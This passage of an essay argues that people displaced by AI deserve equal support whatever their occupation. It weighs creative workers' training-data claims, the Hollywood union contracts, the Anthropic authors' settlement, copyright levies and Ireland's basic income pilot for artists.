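The evidence on musicians is mostly about fear. Almost three quarters of British musicians think unregulated AI threatens their living, according to The Independent. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a survey in which musicians who used AI reported higher earnings than those who did not, though successful musicians may be quicker to try new tools. For actors, The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use* reports that digital replicas of voices and faces have harmed performers especially badly. There is good evidence of lost income among copywriters and translators, fair evidence among illustrators, and still only weak evidence among musicians and actors.

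Some illustrators lose something deeper than income when they lose their work, but occupation is a poor guide to who has lost most. Sandberg (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium in a Turbulent Lake*, points out that many artists see commercial illustration as a chore and might prefer cash to another political cartoon, while others value the commissions as art or as training. Call-centre workers probably differ in the same way, since some like helping callers and others want to leave. An illustrator without clients can also go on drawing, while a call-centre worker who enjoyed the job can't continue it alone.

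### Lost first jobs

Sociologists Petre and Ticona argue in *The Starving Artist vs. A.I.* (2025) that AI most quickly replaces the routine jobs that pay young artists while they improve. This loss does seem particular to creative work. The illustrator Karla Ortiz, who comes from a lower-middle-class family in Puerto Rico, started out colouring comics and making art for video games, and says she could not have lived as an artist without that work. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested that AI will replace the "median human" in most fields but not the best people. Petre and Ticona reply that many great writers were median writers in their twenties.

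Junior staff in other fields are in much the same position as those in creative work. A trainee claims clerk, for example, learns to handle disputes by processing simple claims first. Employers have cut back on young workers across occupations exposed to AI. In creative work and in these other jobs, beginners lose both a wage and the practice that would have led to a higher one.

Unlike trainee clerks, young artists can practise without an employer. But practising unpaid takes money, and Petre and Ticona note that creative fields already favoured people who could afford an unpaid internship. Employers may also respond differently. An insurer that stops hiring trainees will eventually run short of experienced staff, so it has some reason to keep a few. A magazine that buys single drawings has no such reason, because the illustrator it helps to train will probably work for someone else. Work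 for beginners may therefore recover more slowly where clients buy one piece at a time, which is also how a lot of freelance programming is sold.

### The training-data claim

The most popular reason for treating creative workers differently is the **training-data claim**, a creator's claim to consent or payment because a company used their work to train an AI model. In a survey of 13,574 British authors, only 7% of those who knew that AI companies had used their work had given permission, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. Most did not object to training if companies asked and paid. The creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) all wanted payment, but some did not want credit, because they feared that bad output from a model trained on their work would hurt their reputations.

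Some people defend creative workers' claim over the use of their work in AI training on grounds of consent, arguing that a company should not use what someone made without asking. Others appeal to contribution, arguing that people who helped to make a profitable product should share in the profit. Neither argument depends on job loss, so workers can have the claim without being displaced. In the University of Cambridge survey *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely*, 59% of published novelists said they knew that companies had used their work for training, and 39% said AI had already reduced their income. At least 20% therefore knew of the use but did not report a loss of income.

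Artists can also lose work to AI when they have no claim against the developer for using their pictures. Suppose a developer gets permission from every artist whose pictures it uses and pays them all. Magazines then buy its image generator and stop hiring illustrators. The illustrators who lose their commissions are as badly off as they would be if the developer had taken the pictures without asking.

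The two claims also lead to different payments. Suppose a developer owes artists $1 for each picture it used. One illustrator has 5,000 pictures in the training set and as many clients as ever. Another has no pictures in it but has lost $16,000 a year in commissions. The developer owes the first illustrator $5,000 and the second nothing, while a scheme for displaced workers would pay only the second.

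A third ground for the claim is harder for defenders of parity to answer. Many artists complain that companies used their work to build the models that replaced them, which sounds like an injury the companies should pay damages for. For a single artist, the causal link is weak. If a model learned from two billion pictures and 500 were hers, it would have worked just as well without them, and her clients would still have left. Artists as a group have a better case, because there would be no image generator without their pictures. If training without consent is wrong, they may be able to claim part of their lost income from the developers. But this is a claim against particular companies for a wrong, so illustrators who lose work to a fully licensed model would not have it, though they would need support just as much.

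People disagree about whether training AI on pictures without consent is wrong. Sandberg argues that a network learns from pictures more as a student does than by tracing them, and that people who post pictures online may have accepted terms that allow automatic processing. He adds that artists' own rules about copying depend on who is copying and why, and that AI arrived too fast for new rules to develop. Powell, in *Why AI Is the New Sliced Bread*, compares artists to the bakers whose craft went into factory bread without payment, and asks why people who buy sliced bread object to AI pictures. The comparison works well for lost jobs but less well for training, because bakers' methods were common knowledge that no one owned, whereas developers copy specific pictures by identifiable people.

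That distinction still does not separate creative workers from everyone else. Coding models learned from programs that people had posted online. Translation platforms collect more and more of translators' work to improve the software that competes with them, and push them into poorly paid work correcting machine output. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) calls this collection "data dispossession". A call-centre worker's recorded conversations could train the system that takes her calls. If an illustrator has a claim to payment for training, it is hard to see why the call-centre worker does not.

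### An illustrator, a driver and a voice actor

An illustrator could lose her living to an image generator even if no developer had trained on her pictures. She might have spent thirty years drawing on paper for a local publisher, with none of her work online, before the publisher switched to the generator. She would have no claim to payment for training data, so a government that relied only on these payments to address job loss in creative work would not help her.

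Suppose a taxi company records how a driver steers and brakes, uses the recordings to develop a self-driving car, and then dismisses him. Few people would call his work creative, but he has a claim for the loss of his job and another for the use of his work. The company might reply that his wages already paid for whatever he did at work, which has some force if his contract mentioned the recordings. Otherwise, he sold the company his driving and it found a second use for it, just as a developer finds a second use for a picture that a magazine commissioned. His driving may be less original than a drawing, and that may affect how much his contribution is worth, but it doesn't explain why he should get nothing.

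A voice actor whose voice a company clones has the strongest claim, because it is clear whose work went into the product. Suppose she used to record 100 advertisements a year at $300 each. Clients now use a clone of her voice for 40 of them without permission, and generic synthetic voices for the other 60. She can reasonably demand the $12,000 in lost fees from whoever made or used the clone. The remaining $18,000 is an ordinary loss to automation, and her claim to help with it is the same as a displaced clerk's. The wrong is the use of her voice and has little to do with acting, so a receptionist whose employer cloned her voice for its telephone system would have the same complaint.

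Well-known artists have a similar grievance about style. The picture-book illustrator Chris Haughton got the image generator Midjourney to draw a squirrel in his style, according to Publishers Weekly, and one dataset contained the cover of one of his books 88 times. Ortiz told Petre and Ticona that AI companies were using her reputation. Few call-centre workers have a style that strangers could recognise, so this complaint belongs mainly to creative workers. But it is a complaint about imitation, and Haughton could make it even if he had lost no commissions.

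### Special worth and public value

*Synthetic Disenchantment* (Blog of the APA, 2025) defends the common intuition that human creative work is worth more than an AI's, even when the two are hard to tell apart. If this is right, people have a reason to buy human art, and perhaps to be sad when they see less of it. It doesn't follow that a former illustrator needs more help than a former call-centre worker. If support depended on the worth of what people made, a government would have to rank occupations, and there is no obvious reason to rank someone who illustrated cereal boxes above someone who cared for old people.

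Much of the work AI has displaced is also not the kind people have in mind when they call art special. Chin and colleagues give blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions as examples of writing that clients may now do with ChatGPT. Dean thinks the people at risk are mostly professionals working to someone else's brief, while amateurs who paint for pleasure and artists who sell to collectors have little to fear.

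Special treatment would also require someone to decide who counts as creative. CREAATIF, a British research project on freelancers in the creative industries, included technicians, producers and translators, who aren't always seen as creators. If AI generates a film, the lighting technician loses as much work as the screenwriter, so paying only one of them more would be hard to defend to the other.

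A better argument for special treatment is that culture is partly a public good, meaning people benefit from it without paying. A town gains from having musicians and writers even if most residents never buy a ticket or a book, so buyers alone will pay for too little art. Inter Press Service's *Generative AI Could Deepen Inequality, Revenue Losses in Creative Industries* (2026) reports that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, wants new investment to keep creative work viable, partly for the sake of cultural diversity and social cohesion.

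This is a good reason to fund art, but it is a poor guide to helping displaced artists. Suppose a government has $10 million for culture. It would benefit the public most by funding plays, novels and local music that would not otherwise exist, and many recipients would never have lost work to AI. An illustrator of insurance brochures would probably get nothing, even if she had lost her whole income. Arts funding also comes with conditions. Sandberg asks whether it would go to anyone who makes art or only to good artists, and whether the art would have to fit mainstream values. Those are reasonable questions about a grant, but help for someone who has lost a job should not depend on the answers.

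It is also uncertain how much culture would suffer. Silk (2025) imagines a world where fewer people make a living from art but more people make it for themselves, and doubts that art would be worse off. Someone could agree and still think working artists should be protected. The best reply to Silk is Petre and Ticona's worry about beginners, since some kinds of art take years of full-time practice. If they are right, a government has a reason to pay for young artists' training apart from what it owes them as jobseekers.

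### Freelance work and irregular income

Suppose an illustrator used to complete 40 commissions a year at $1,000 each. Clients now offer her 30 at $800, so her income falls from $40,000 to $24,000, and she loses $32,000 over two years. A call-centre worker on $40,000 loses her job, spends six months out of work and then takes a job at $32,000. She also loses $32,000 over two years. In most American states the call-centre worker could claim roughly $10,000 in unemployment insurance, while the illustrator would normally get nothing.

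Freelancers may also lose work sooner. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracked firms' spending on freelance platforms and AI providers. The share of spending that went to freelance platforms fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Ramp (2026), the payments company where Stevens works. Ramp's explanation is that firms can let a freelancer's contract lapse without severance pay or a dismissal process, and that freelancers mostly do well-defined tasks, which language models are good at. Hiring was unusually strong in 2021, so AI may account for only part of the fall.

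The difference between the two workers matters for how a government should pay support, because a scheme that pays only after a dismissal will miss the illustrator. Her claim is as strong as the other woman's, since both lost the same amount through no fault of their own. Irregular income is also found outside creative work. Nearly a third of American translators and interpreters were self-employed in 2023, according to Slator, and many programmers, cleaners and drivers are freelancers. A benefit designed for irregular incomes should cover them as well.

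A harsher reply is that artists chose a risky career. More people have always wanted to draw for a living than clients would pay for, and an illustrator who knew this accepted some risk of having too little work. But she could hardly have foreseen the risk from AI. Sandberg recalls that a well-known 2013 study of automation gave fine artists, including illustrators, a 4.2% chance of seeing their jobs transformed. Anyone who relied on that estimate when choosing illustration had good reason to think it was among the occupations safest from automation. As in other occupations, the reply is stronger against people who start now.

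### The version that survives

The parity argument holds for support. People who lose the same things through displacement have the same claim to help, whatever work they did. Its original, broader conclusion fails because governments still have to decide whether developers need permission to train on people's work and how much art the public should pay for. But those questions would remain even if no artist had lost a job, and the one about permission also matters to drivers, translators and programmers.

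This narrower version rules out both a displacement benefit only for artists and an unemployment system that covers clerks but not illustrators. It also leaves the question of how to treat people who have both kinds of claim. If a developer pays an illustrator for using her old pictures, the money is the price of something she made, like the proceeds from selling a painting, and an insurance scheme should not cut her benefits because of it. But damages for lost work repair part of the loss itself, so for the voice actor who recovers $12,000 in fees, a public scheme should count only the other $18,000.

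## Contracts, licence fees and public income for creative workers

Creative workers have secured more protection and compensation over AI than most other workers. Hollywood unions have negotiated contract terms, authors have won a $1.5 billion settlement, and Ireland pays some artists a weekly income. But little of this money is meant for people who have lost their work.

### What the writers' union won

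The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike requires studios to tell writers when material they are given contains AI output, and bars studios from forcing writers to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The contract also lets the union challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

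These terms protect writers who have been hired. The union's opening proposal shows its reasoning most clearly. AI text could not have counted as source material for an adaptation, so studios would have had to hire a human writer at the full negotiated rate instead of paying a writer less to polish an AI draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, praised this as a smart strategy during the talks. But neither the proposal nor these terms provide income for writers whom no studio hires.

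The 2026 agreement, which runs until May 2030, keeps the 2023 terms. The WGA's summary lists one addition on AI, which requires a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system to notify the union. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. It had wanted guaranteed payment, but the studios refused, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026).

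For a writer who is out of work, the changes to health insurance matter more. The union's health fund lets writers earn points in good years and spend them on cover between jobs. The WGA says the industry has shrunk, leaving fewer jobs and more people relying on their points, though it does not blame AI for this. Over the four years, the companies will pay at least $280 million more into the fund, but points will be harder to earn and will buy less. A writer who makes $130,000 a year now earns two points a year but will earn none from 2027, when the first point will require $200,000. Ten points, the minimum a writer can use, now buy a year of cover under the main plan. From 2027 they will buy only six months, with two points left over, though they will still buy a year under a cheaper plan with a narrower choice of doctors.

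The fund came under strain, as any insurance pool does when its members lose work together. The union has saved it partly by reducing the benefit most like unemployment insurance.

### The "Tilly tax"

Before its 2026 talks with the studios, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA was expected to demand that producers who used a synthetic performer pay a compensation fund what a union member would have earned in the role, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. Contracts define synthetic performers as digital creations that look like real people, but not like anyone in particular, and are not voiced by a human. People in the industry called this the "Tilly tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood.

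The charge on synthetic performers would raise little money, as would an automation tax high enough to save jobs. If an actor would cost $20,000 and a synthetic performer $5,000, a $20,000 charge would bring the cost of the synthetic performer to $25,000, so a producer would pay it only for something an actor can't provide.

Studio sources told TheWrap that the charge was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The contract that members later ratified, with 91.4% in favour according to Screen Daily, instead sets conditions for using them. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers agree that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must show that it adds more than a digital replica of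 a real actor would, and a real actor must consent to a replica and be paid for it. Producers must also notify the union and bargain with it first. If they break these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than the actor's pay.

TheWrap reports that the contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, thinks this uncertainty will discourage producers from using synthetic performers, as will a process he expects to take about a month. That is plausible for a film with a fixed shooting schedule, but the deterrent could weaken over four years if synthetic performers become much cheaper and arbitrators turn out to be lenient.

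The union already has a version of the charge in advertising. Under its 2025 commercials contract, summarised by SAG-AFTRA (2025), an advertiser that uses a synthetic performer alongside at least one human on camera must pay one and a half session fees, plus the usual benefit contributions and any applicable fees for running the advertisement. At a hypothetical session fee of $800, that is $1,200 plus $282 in contributions at the standard rate of 23.5%, before any fees for running the advertisement.

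All of this goes to the union's benefit funds. The actor who would have played the part gets nothing directly, and may have lost the earnings needed to qualify for the benefits. The charge is also least certain where it matters most, in advertisements with no human performers, because the two sides must negotiate the amount. The advertisers' negotiators, Marcus, Isselin and Faro, refer to the contribution "if any" in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (2025).

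Even so, the unions have moved faster than legislators. Crabtree-Ireland told a workers' summit in March that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, Fortune (2026) reports. Few other creative workers can do the same. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow points out that Hollywood writers can bargain with all the major employers at once, which is illegal in nearly every other labour market. He wants Congress to give that right to everyone, including cashiers and truck drivers. This would help claims clerks as well as illustrators, but only while employers still need them, because a strike doesn't much threaten a company that is about to replace the strikers.

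### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for using pirated books. The judge found in 2025 that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that the company had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to AP (2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

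The Anthropic copyright settlement covers 482,460 books, and claims were filed for 440,490 of them. Each claimed book is due about $3,127 after legal fees and costs, according to a calculation reproduced in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). If the publishing contract is still in force, author and publisher split the money equally by default, which leaves the author with about $1,560. An author whose rights have reverted keeps the whole amount. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and stands to receive about $21 million. Authors whose publishers never registered the copyright get nothing. According to the settlement's official website in November, the first instalment, about 70% of each award, was expected to go out in the week of 23 November.

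Like other payments for the use of people's work, the money depends on copyright ownership, not lost income. A novelist with 20 books on the list, all still in print with publishers, receives about $31,000 even if she has lost no income to AI. A cover artist whose publishers now generate covers with AI receives nothing if she has no share in a book's copyright.

The settlement was never meant to support displaced workers, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. It does not pay for training AI models on books either. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that authors in the settlement give up only claims about past acquisition and copying, and keep any claims about what Anthropic's models produce. Anthropic has stated that none of its commercially released language models were trained on the two pirate collections.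 If other courts agree that training is lawful, a developer that buys its books will owe authors little more than the cover price. Many other cases are pending, so authors may yet win a broader right.

### Why a right to refuse may not pay

EFF argues that if Congress required AI companies to get permission before training on someone's work, the largest media companies would benefit more than artists. A few companies buy most creative work, and they can add a clause to their standard contracts that hands over the training rights. Game companies already make voice actors begin recording sessions by waiving any right to control whether a model is trained on their voices.

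Suppose a comics publisher buys drawings for $500 each, under a contract that includes training rights. It then licenses 100,000 of them to an AI developer for $2 million, or $20 a drawing, and uses the resulting image generator instead of commissioning new drawings. The publisher keeps the whole licence fee, and the illustrators lose their commissions.

Doctorow, who also works for EFF, offers music sampling as a precedent. Early hip-hop artists used snippets of other people's records without permission, often from musicians who had been badly underpaid. Courts and record companies gradually made permission necessary. Three companies now control 70% of recordings, he writes, and a musician who wants a sample generally has to sign with one of them and hand back about $500 of the advance. That money typically goes to the company, not the musician who made the original recording.

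The precedent suggests a risk for illustrators but does not prove that the same will happen to them. Companies already hold the rights to old recordings, whereas many illustrators still own their pictures and could license them directly. But an illustrator who needs next month's commission will find it hard to refuse a contract.

The legal scholar Mantegna (2024), in *ARTificial*, adds that copyright cases are expensive and unpredictable for individuals, and that people often fail to claim their share of class actions. The Anthropic settlement is evidence against her point about unclaimed shares, since claims covered 91% of the eligible books, but it supports her concern that the usual intermediaries will take the money. She also objects that paying only for creative contributions would divide the workers AI depends on, because people who label training data or moderate content would get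 nothing from copyright.

### The case for paid licensing

The best argument for licensing is that it keeps artists in business rather than supporting them after they lose their livelihoods. In *AI and the visual arts*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Wang and Turner Lee (2025) argue that artists may stop making or showing new work if AI companies can use it without paying. An illustrator who hides her portfolio to keep it out of a training set also hides it from clients. If developers need her permission, she can display her work and decide whether the fee is worth it. Wang and Turner Lee want Congress to set general rules because otherwise artists must fight much richer companies in court, case by case.

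Licence fees also make image generators more expensive, which helps human illustrators compete, though probably only slightly. If a developer paid $2 billion for its training data and customers made 100 billion pictures, the licences would add two cents to the cost of each one.

The US Copyright Office's refusal to register works generated entirely by AI may do more to protect jobs than any fee. It leaves anyone free to copy those works, so a studio that wants to own its film has a reason to hire a human writer. EFF and Doctorow both see this as one of the stronger obstacles to replacing creative workers. The rule gives less protection to people who write product descriptions, since few shops care whether a rival copies theirs. Wang and Turner Lee point out that the office cannot detect AI material unless someone discloses it. The office learned that the pictures in the comic book *Zarya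 of the Dawn* came from Midjourney only because the author had said so publicly.

### Levies and collecting societies

Doctorow prefers **collective licensing**, in which an organisation licenses many people's work at once and individuals cannot bargain away their right. Under a levy, which works in a similar way, AI companies would pay a set charge and a collecting society would distribute the money to rightsholders. Many European countries already have a levy like this on copying devices.

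A levy solves the problem of the comics publisher, as long as the law reserves a share for the creator that no contract can take away. But if the society divides the money by the number of works each person owns, people who have lost income and own few works will still receive little.

The society could set aside part of a levy for members in hardship. If the levy raised $100 million and the society set aside $20 million, it could give $4,000 each to 5,000 members whose income had fallen sharply. That would reach displaced artists, but it would also create a displacement benefit for one trade, which the parity argument rules out. It makes more sense to use a levy to pay people for the use of their work and to leave lost income to a scheme that covers everyone.

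### Ireland's basic income for artists

In 2022 Ireland began paying 2,000 artists and creative arts workers €325 a week (€16,900 a year) under a pilot called Basic Income for the Arts. The government chose them by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants, including some who had only recently finished training. Recipients could earn any amount on top of the payment. For comparison, researchers also followed 1,000 applicants who were not selected, which makes this one of the better-tested schemes for creative workers.

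According to a government-commissioned cost-benefit study of Ireland's basic income pilot for artists, recipients' monthly income from art rose by more than €500 on average, while their income from other work fell by about €280. They also relied less on other benefits. The study estimated the return to society at €1.39 for every euro spent. Much of that return is the estimated value of art to audiences, which is less certain than the effects on income. In 2026 the government approved a three-year successor scheme with the same weekly payment and again 2,000 places.

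The payment reaches artists directly, with no publisher or studio taking a share, but selection does not depend on whether an artist has lost work. An illustrator who had lost every client to AI had about a one in four chance of being drawn, the same as a painter whose sales were rising. A lottery is a fair way to share out a limited number of arts grants, and it spares officials from judging whose art is good. But it would fail as insurance, because about three in four people with valid claims would get nothing.

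Ireland can therefore justify excluding clerks and drivers only because the scheme's purpose is to support art as a public good. If the government presented the payment as help for people displaced by AI, the exclusion would be unjustified under the parity argument. The results also fit the purpose of supporting art better than that of helping displaced workers. Recipients moved from other jobs towards art, which is a success for arts policy. For an illustrator whose market is disappearing, that move might only postpone the search for another living, unless she would rather keep drawing for less money.

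The scheme is most useful to other workers as an example of how to handle irregular earnings. Suppose an illustrator earns €6,000 in March and nothing in April or May. A benefit tested against monthly income would stop in March and might take weeks to restart. The Irish payment arrives every week whatever she earns, which makes it simple but expensive to extend. Paying all of the original eligible applicants would have cost about €140 million a year, four times as much as the pilot.

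A cheaper scheme for freelancers in any trade could use yearly tax records. If an illustrator or taxi driver had averaged $40,000 over three years and now expected to earn $24,000, the government could pay half the difference, $8,000, in equal monthly instalments and correct the amount after the next tax return. People who underestimated their earnings would have to repay some of the money, which would be hard for anyone who had already spent it. Capping repayments would reduce this risk but cost the government more. Someone who had never earned anything would get nothing from this formula and would need a minimum payment like the proposed jobseeker's allowance.
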